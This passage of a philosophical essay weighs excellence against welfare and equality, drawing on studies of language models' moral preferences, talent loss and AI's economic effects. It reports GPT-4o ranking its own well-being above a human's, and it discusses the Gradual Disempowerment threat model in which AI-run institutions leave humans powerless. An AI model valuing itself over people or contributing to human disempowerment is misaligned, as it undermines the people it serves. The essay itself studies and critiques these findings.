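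Llama 4 Maverick's answers are particularly hard to interpret. It showed no preference for a more capable human over a less capable chimpanzee, but strongly favoured one human over many dogs. Someone who believed all sentient beings had equal status could give the first answer but would struggle to defend the second.

The chimpanzee dilemmas may have produced the apparent concern for ability. Each gives one individual high capacity and the other low capacity, with little else to guide a choice, so a model may treat capacity as the point of the question. Jotautaitė and colleagues say it's unclear whether models would do the same with a plainly irrelevant feature if the question emphasised it. If a model favoured the taller of two chimpanzees whenever the question mentioned height, its preference for the cleverer one would be much weaker evidence that it values ability. The models may also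 have been trained on these questionnaires and learned which answers people admire.

The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may answer differently. We can't safely predict their answers by extrapolating from older models either. When the same researchers asked 17 models to judge 1,003 statements that treated animals as things to eat, wear or hunt, greater capability had no consistent effect on their judgments. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet called 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements morally wrong.

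### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that language models develop coherent value systems as they become more capable. They tested more than twenty models, including GPT-4o and several Llama and Qwen models, by repeatedly asking each to choose between two described outcomes. They then gave each outcome a number, called its utility, so that a larger gap between two utilities meant that the model more reliably chose the outcome with the higher one.

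From these numbers they calculated exchange rates between lives. They assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so that going from one life saved to ten adds as much as going from ten to 100. In symbols:

*U(N) = a × ln N + b*

Here *N* is the number of lives, and *a* and *b* are numbers fitted separately for each group of people. Suppose *a* is 1 for both Japanese and American lives, but *b* is 2.3 higher for Japanese lives. Since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, ten American lives have about the same utility as one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues reported roughly this exchange rate for GPT-4o. They also found that GPT-4o ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

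These figures alarmed many readers, but the logarithm makes them very sensitive to the fitted numbers. If the gap between the two groups were 4.6 instead of 2.3, the exchange rate would be 100 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. A modest error in the fitted numbers can therefore make a model look much worse or much better than it is. The comparison also concerned nationality, which is not relevant to arguments about ability and moral status.

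A forced choice can also make a habit look like a preference. Someone who must pick either a red sock or a blue one may pick red every time without caring which they get. Similarly, a model with no real preference between two groups will appear to value one many times more than the other if its answers depend on nationality and very little on the numbers. Consistent answers don't rule this out, because a habit can also produce them.

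In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in a question's format could greatly change the preferences that models expressed. When they repeated the comparison of lives and allowed GPT-4o to say it was indifferent, it usually did. The exchange rates therefore depend heavily on whether researchers allow that answer. The model may still have preferences, since its makers may have trained it to give diplomatic answers.

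In October 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium applied the exchange-rate method to newer models. Most models' choices still implied that some groups were worth far more than others, but Grok 4 Fast's choices were much more equal. The blog post was not peer reviewed, and it kept the forced choice that weakened the original study. Still, the Grok result suggests that training a capable model does not inevitably produce unequal exchange rates.

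A stronger test would repeat the same question in many wordings, reverse the order of the options and allow indifference as an answer. It would then include a task with consequences, such as dividing a budget between two clinics, without drawing attention to who their patients were. If the model favoured the same group throughout, it would be reasonable to say it had a stable value. Even then, training might have produced a value that nobody intended or would defend.

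### Judgements as evidence about value

Surveys can show when philosophers are wrong about what "we" would say. Nozick was right that most people would refuse his experience machine as he described it, but the answers people give when researchers change the starting point suggest he was less right about why. Perfectionists and desire theorists who rely on the original refusals should therefore give them less weight.

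An experiment can show that people's judgements depend on something irrelevant, such as which life is familiar, but not which judgement to keep. Perhaps attachment to ordinary life makes people underrate the experience machine, or attachment to the machine makes De Brigard's students underrate reality. To decide, we need a reason to think people judge more clearly in one situation than in the other.

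The number of people who agree doesn't settle much by itself. Rashdall thought that probably nobody would hesitate over the racial sacrifice he described, and he may have been nearly right about the readers he had in mind. Agreement is better evidence when people reach it independently and have no stake in the answer. Every participant in the studies of humans and chimpanzees was human, so they all had a stake. Language models aren't neutral either, because they learned from what humans wrote and their makers then trained them to give answers that humans would approve of.

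None of these studies directly tests whether excellence is good apart from welfare. Saving a clever monkey may reflect respect for its mind, concern for the happy life it could lead, or curiosity about what it would do next. To isolate excellence, researchers would have to ask people about a case like the great proof that nobody ever reads, and check that they weren't imagining a use for it.

Even if nine in ten people said that such a proof made the world better, a welfarist could attribute their admiration to the usefulness of most discoveries. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing people who grew up with different attitudes to science. If admiration depended entirely on upbringing, a perfectionist could still reply that people also have to learn to recognise good music.

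## Evidence on excellence, inequality and AI

Someone who believes that great proofs make the world better still has to decide who should get the money, teaching and power to produce more of them. Concentrating these resources might lead to the finest work, or it might waste the talent of everyone who gets none. This question is partly factual, and economists have measured some of the relevant facts.

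### Rawls on excellence as a principle of justice

Rawls distinguishes strict from moderate perfectionism. On the strict version, society should arrange its institutions to maximise achievement in art, science and culture. The moderate version balances excellence against other principles. It might require the rich to give up luxuries to meet the basic needs of the poor, but not require society to close its opera houses so that the poor can have a few more small pleasures. Moderate perfectionism becomes more demanding as a society grows richer, because excellence then competes less with basic needs.

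Rawls tests both versions by imagining an "original position", a meeting in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own talents, wealth or beliefs. Everyone knows they may turn out to have religious or cultural commitments they couldn't bear to lose. If the group agreed to maximise excellence, the state might later suppress a small sect that one of them belongs to for the sake of higher culture. He thinks nobody would take that risk, so everyone would choose the greatest equal liberty instead.

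Rawls accepts that one person's work is often unquestionably better than another's, and that people's activities differ vastly in value, but he objects to the state using such judgements to assign rights and shares.

Rawls also argues that strict perfectionism gives equal rights a weak foundation. Suppose a society has three research grants to divide among three researchers, and each researcher's first grant adds 5 units of knowledge. If one gifted researcher's second and third grants would add 6 and 7 units, giving her all three produces 18 units, compared with 15 from an equal division. If her later grants would add only 4 and 3 units, giving her all three produces 12, so an equal division is better. A society that maximises excellence will share things equally only if returns diminish, and Rawls sees little reason to expect diminishing returns from highly talented people. He makes the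 same point about rights and opportunities.

Finally, he thinks standards of excellence are too unsettled to guide public decisions. For instance, people who can't show that a sexual relationship harms anyone may call it degrading and demand a ban, when they are really expressing personal taste or the habits of their class.

Under Rawls's principles, the directors of the charitable fund may support the mathematician with voluntary donations. The state may also pay her if the taxpayers consent, or if her work will benefit the least advantaged in the long run. But it may not tax unwilling people to fund a useless proof merely because the proof is valuable in itself.

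A perfectionist can reply that Rawls gets this result by assuming that the people in the original position have no commitment to excellence. He admits that they would choose differently if they already accepted a duty to advance knowledge and the arts, and the perfectionist thinks they should accept it. He also concedes that moderate perfectionism is hard to argue against. His argument is more persuasive as a warning to people who are confident in their own taste, since the officials who judge excellence may not share it.

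### Why excellence may favour equality

Hurka notes that some perfectionists have opposed equality while others have favoured equal material shares, depending largely on which goods they valued. His 1993 book gives several reasons why a perfectionist should often want more equality. People differ less in their capacity for excellence than their reputations suggest, because excellence takes many forms. Someone with no gift for physics may run a complicated project brilliantly. Money also does more to promote excellence when it goes to people who have little. Almost anyone needs food, schooling and some free time to develop her abilities, but a second house adds little to a philosopher's work. People also often become excellent together, as musicians do in an orchestra.

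Hurka's point about money is compatible with Rawls's doubts about diminishing returns, because personal income differs from the resources a project needs. A physicist doesn't do better physics when her salary rises from $200,000 to $400,000. But her laboratory may need a very large budget before it can discover anything, because a half-built particle accelerator is useless for research. A perfectionist could therefore support fairly equal incomes and very unequal research budgets.

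The argument from diminishing returns has critics even when it concerns ordinary welfare. Schmidtz (2012) rejects it in *On the Utility of Equal Shares*. In his main example, a farmer who has eaten enough will plant his second sack of corn, while a hungry neighbour would eat it. Giving the sack to the neighbour does more good today, but planting it produces more food next year. Similarly, redistribution could reduce the money available for long-term projects such as the mathematician's. How often it does so depends on what people would do with the money. Rich people spend some of theirs on luxuries such as yachts, and poor families also invest, for example by keeping a daughter at school.

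The philosopher Thomas Nagel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues more directly for inequality. He thinks that creating the best things matters as much as spreading things that are merely good enough, and that creating them requires specialised education for people with unusual gifts. In his view, no form of equality can be right if it lets haute cuisine and exquisite houses disappear because not everyone can have them. This is a good reason to keep some exquisite houses, but it doesn't show that anyone has to be rich enough to own one, since a city could maintain them for visitors.

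A perfectionist can also agree with Nagel that excellence requires inequality and still favor limiting inequality for the sake of another value, such as fairness. She would then have to accept some loss of excellence, and how much depends on where the excellent people come from.

### The 2024 exchange about vitalism

Two bloggers argued in 2024 over whether people who admire greatness need to oppose helping the weak. They were debating vitalism, the view that people should promote strength, life and greatness instead of happiness. In Astral Codex Ten's *Altruism And Vitalism As Fellow Travelers*, Scott Alexander defines altruism as trying to increase happiness and reduce suffering across a society, and vitalism as trying to increase the society's strength, meaning its ability to achieve goals and, as a tie-breaker, to win wars.

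On these definitions, curing diseases, creating wealth and inventing things serve both aims. The aims diverge only in extreme cases, where Alexander thinks each becomes absurd. An altruist who maximised only pleasure might put everyone on a heroin drip, and a vitalist who maximised only military strength would bulldoze cathedrals to build tank factories. Alexander concludes that both sides should focus on ordinary cases.

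Alexander applies this to malaria, since some vitalists complain that charities waste money on people too weak to survive. Most victims are small children, who die because their immune systems are immature. He estimates that saving one Kenyan life costs $4,000, and that an average Kenyan who earns $2,000 a year for thirty years adds $60,000 to the world's output, a net gain of $56,000. The true gain is smaller, since a four-year-old won't start work for a decade or more, but it would probably still exceed the cost.

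He also disputes the idea that war and suffering produce greatness. The United States has invented far more since 1945 than Iraq, which has had many more wars at home, and the founders of several great technology companies had comfortable childhoods. These examples are selective, and the two countries differ in many ways besides war, but they do show that greatness doesn't require misery. Reginster's reading of Nietzsche allows for this, because someone who lives comfortably can still meet plenty of resistance in a difficult proof.

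In *Altruism and Nietzscheanism Aren't Fellow Travelers*, Panickssery replies that Alexander has defined vitalism wrongly. The Nietzschean wants norms that help the highest type of person flourish, or at least don't get in that person's way, rather than norms that spread strength through the population. On this view, society should not tell exceptional people that their suffering is bad, pressure them to be altruistic through culture or taxes, or resent them for standing out.

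The disagreement affects ordinary policy. Arjun Panickssery mentions giving geniuses more education and lower taxes, and giving the poorest and least healthy people lower priority. Most American federal spending goes to social services and insurance for the sick, poor and elderly. As an extreme case, he imagines a society like Sparta where 10% of people are citizens who write poetry and 90% are slaves who are kept out of their way. A test of quality, instead of birth, decides who belongs to each group.

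Classical Sparta produced little art, which makes it an awkward model for people who value poetry. Many historians think this was partly because its citizens had to keep training for war against their own slaves. Holding down nine-tenths of the population may leave an elite less time for great achievements.

Panickssery is right about Nietzsche, who asks what morality does to the highest people and seldom asks how strong everyone is on average. Alexander asks what people should produce more of, while Panickssery asks whom the rules should serve. Someone could therefore agree with Alexander about malaria and still think a great composer has no duty to pay for the cure.

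Alexander found it hard to decide how far excellence excuses people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Matt Yglesias Considered As The Nietzschean Superman*, the post that started the exchange, he discusses a former kickboxing champion who was awaiting trial for sexual assault and human trafficking. If we subtract the man's vices from his athletic and business virtues, the result might be positive if he were a good enough kickboxer. Alexander finds it more natural to say that no amount of skill could make up for such crimes. He worries that this brings back the whole morality that Nietzsche attacked, but it needn't, because people can accept a rule against violence and still admire good kickboxing.

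Panickssery suggests that the two outlooks could be reconciled if only a few people can advance humanity and everyone else can only get in the way, since altruists could then accept special treatment for the highest people. A commenter on his post, who came from a country that had grown much richer within a generation, disputed that premise. The commenter argued that development lets more gifted people realise their potential, perhaps raising the number who do so from one in a million to ten or even a hundred.

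### Lost talent

The best American evidence comes from *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), in which Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children of parents in the top 1% by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children of parents who earned less than the median.

Using test scores from New York City schools, Bell and colleagues found that mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between children from richer and poorer families. Even among the children who did best at mathematics, those from richer families were much more likely to become inventors.

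Exposure to inventors seems to explain part of the rest. Children who moved to places with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, often in the same narrow field as the adults around them. Girls were more likely to invent if they grew up near female inventors, but not if they grew up near male ones. Bell and colleagues calculate that America would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from less wealthy families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families.

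That figure measures the gap and doesn't predict what any policy would achieve. Some of the extra inventors would otherwise have been good doctors or teachers, and a patent may protect a trivial invention. But the same pattern appears among inventors with the most-cited patents, so the missing inventions would not all have been trivial.

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé (2020) followed people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Higher scores predicted more mathematical publications later. But contestants from low-income countries published 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from high-income countries with the same score.

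The olympiad study probably understates the loss, since a teenager who reaches a given score without expert coaching may be more talented than one who had it. The study also leaves out children who never heard of the competition. But some of the missing mathematicians may have chosen well-paid work in finance or engineering and been happier there, and a welfarist would want to know that before calling their talent wasted.

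Both studies are evidence against a vitalist's belief that great people will rise wherever they are born. If that were true, people with equal scores would achieve roughly equal amounts. The studies also fit the earlier calculation that the best person in a large group is likely to be better than the best in a small one. Wide access to enhancement, which Bostrom wants, would serve excellence for the same reason, as well as fairness.

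But the evidence on lost talent supports searching widely for talent more than it supports equality. Suppose a vitalist has $1 million to give away. At Alexander's figure of $4,000 per life saved, malaria prevention would save 250 children. If one child in a million is a potential genius, the chance that a genius is among them is about 1 in 4,000. The same money could instead provide $50,000 each towards the education of twenty olympiad contestants from poor countries, who have already shown their talent. The altruist should fund malaria prevention and the vitalist should fund the scholarships, so their priorities differ even in an ordinary case.

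The vitalist may also want to concentrate talented people in a few places. In a later study of olympiad medallists, Agarwal, Gaulé and colleagues found that those who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who moved to other countries, after allowing for their teenage scores. Some of the difference may come from ambition or other qualities that the scores don't measure. If the rest comes from American universities, recruiting everywhere and training people in a few very good departments promotes excellence.

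Evidence on whether tax cuts increase innovation is mixed. Bell and colleagues argued in another paper that cutting top tax rates would produce few extra inventors, because children who have never met an inventor don't respond to taxes on patent income. Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues (2022) found that in American states over the twentieth century, higher taxes reduced innovation and drove inventors elsewhere. Both can be right, since people who already invent may respond to taxes more than children who might become inventors.

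### Whether AI narrows or widens gaps in skill

AI could spread expert help to people who have never had it, or give the most help to those who already do well. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found strong evidence for the first possibility in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). They studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI system to suggest replies during conversations. Agents with the system resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. The gain was about 30% for the least experienced, while the best agents worked only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

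Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024) found almost the reverse in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the others an ordinary business guide. The adviser made no difference on average. But owners who were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who were doing badly did about 8% worse, which widened the gap between them.

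The two settings differ in how much judgement the user needs. The support system had learned from past conversations, so it could pass on what the best agents already did. A new agent faced a fairly standard problem and could usually improve a reply by accepting the suggestion. The business owners had to decide what to ask, which advice to follow and how to carry it out. Sensible suggestions may be of little use to an owner who can't tell which of them suits a failing shop. Otis and colleagues suggest that the struggling owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems.

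Also, the best agents were already close to the limit of how well anyone can answer a routine customer question, whereas a capable business owner can keep turning good advice into more profit.

Two studies from early 2026 suggest that open-ended work still favours experienced people. In *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, Simone Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024. Beginners used it more than experienced programmers, but only the experienced ones became measurably more productive. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, examined about 41 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. The study also found that AI use narrowed the range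 of topics scientists studied by nearly 5%.

The scientists in these figures may not owe all of their success to AI, because ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may be the first to adopt it. More papers also don't necessarily mean more knowledge. If all scientists move to topics with plentiful data, their individual careers may flourish while they collectively explore fewer topics. One widely reported 2024 paper can't be used as evidence, because MIT, where its author was a student, said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data. The paper claimed that AI nearly doubled the output of the best materials scientists and did little for the weakest.

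A perfectionist also cares whether people become better or merely produce better work. When the support system broke down, agents who had used it still performed better than before, which suggests that they had learned from it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found the opposite in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar code library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz, while those who couldn't scored 67%. People who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who had it write the code, though these smaller groups weren't randomly assigned.

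An employer might be happy with either result as long as the code works, but a perfectionist who values understanding would count the 17 points as a loss, even if the programmers' work looked just as good. All these studies are about tools that help a person do a job, so we can't learn from them what happens to people's skills or influence when AI does the whole job.

### Losing influence when nobody needs one's labour

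A country could pay everyone a generous income from the profits of automated companies and still leave most people with no say in how it is run. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) explains how this might happen without any AI system seeking or seizing power.

The argument starts from the idea that large institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so people can put pressure on institutions by refusing to take part as well as by voting. If AI does the work, governments can live on taxes from automated companies and lose much of their reason to keep citizens educated and content. The companies can use their wealth to influence the law. Any company or country that insists on keeping humans involved may lose to less scrupulous competitors, and each step in this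 process may look reasonable to the people who take it.

Governments funded mainly by oil offer a partial comparison. Several give their citizens comfortable lives and very little power. Norway is an encouraging exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that institutions have to be strong before the revenue begins.

Another objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that politicians in many countries eagerly court pensioners, who don't work. This shows that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners also have working children, and most workers expect to need a pension themselves. It is less certain that votes would protect a whole population if no important group still depended on its work and AI systems ran the police and the army.

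Some of the people building AI fear such an outcome for themselves. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (Qureshi, 2026) describes what Sun, a journalist, learned from interviewing AI researchers in San Francisco off the record. The researchers disagreed about the long run. Some expected more jobs than ever, while others expected a "permanent underclass" of people with nothing to sell and no way to rise. But most expected many people to lose their jobs within a few years. When Sun asked how an ordinary 17-year-old should prepare, almost all said they had no idea.

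Sun found that people gave this fear as one reason for working on AI, since those who own part of the technology expect to be safe. A person can reason this way without thinking she deserves more than others. But if enough people reason this way, they help create the division they are trying to escape.

Sun also met a few people who didn't mind humans losing control. One told her he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running the show. Another imagined people without jobs or leverage wearing headsets and enjoying entertainment perfectly tailored to them. He compared this to Nozick's experience machine and said he was more interested in what AI systems would be doing in a thousand years. Sun doesn't name these people, and she doesn't think their views are common in AI companies.

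Sun compares the present with the automation of American factories in the twentieth century. Most of those factories had unions, so managers had to negotiate over safety and link wages to the machines' extra output. Most office workers today have no organisation that could negotiate for them, and she expects angry people to turn to protests and sometimes violence instead. Her comparison also supports Kulveit's argument. Unions could bargain because they could strike, but a strike by people whose work nobody needs puts no pressure on their employer, so workers who want a lasting share of power would have to secure it while they are still useful.

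### A society with superb achievements and a powerless majority

Suppose a country becomes the greatest centre of learning and art in history. A few thousand people, working with advanced AI, make discoveries that Newton couldn't have followed. Everyone else has a good income, excellent medicine and endless entertainment, but their votes no longer change anything.

As with Bernal's human zoo, a welfarist's verdict on the country depends on what she thinks welfare is. If welfare is only pleasure, the country may be close to ideal, but if she counts self-government as a benefit, the majority lacks something important. On a desire theory, people who want a say in their future are worse off without one, but only as long as they want it.

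Every welfarist also has a practical reason to worry, because the majority's comfort depends on the goodwill of rulers it can't remove. If there is even a 2% chance each year that the rulers stop paying, the payments have only about a 36% chance of lasting fifty years.

Maximax approves of the country as long as no alternative would make the best life better. Finding undiscovered geniuses would still be a reason to educate everyone, but a weaker one if the elite could design more gifted successors. A follower of maximax should also check who is responsible for the achievements. If unfeeling machines make all the discoveries and the elite merely owns the machines, the best human life in the country may be less excellent than Goethe's.

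Perfectionists who give everyone's excellence equal weight could reach either verdict. They would regret it if most people spent their days wearing headsets, but enough discoveries by the elite could make up for that loss in the total. If the people outside the elite used their free time to study, play music and raise children well, the country might have more excellence than any before it, but they would still lack the kind Mill thought people develop by governing themselves.

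An inequality-averse theory of power gives the clearest reason to object to the country, since it gives the most weight to those who can do least, as Heitzig and Potham's formula does. No discovery by the elite would make up for the majority's lack of power, because the theory counts discoveries only if they increase what people can do. But members of the majority can travel, learn languages and choose among thousands of hobbies, so a measure based only on private goals might give them more power than a medieval king. The theory therefore condemns the country only if it includes goals that people can reach only together, such as changing a law, and discounts any option that someone else can take away.
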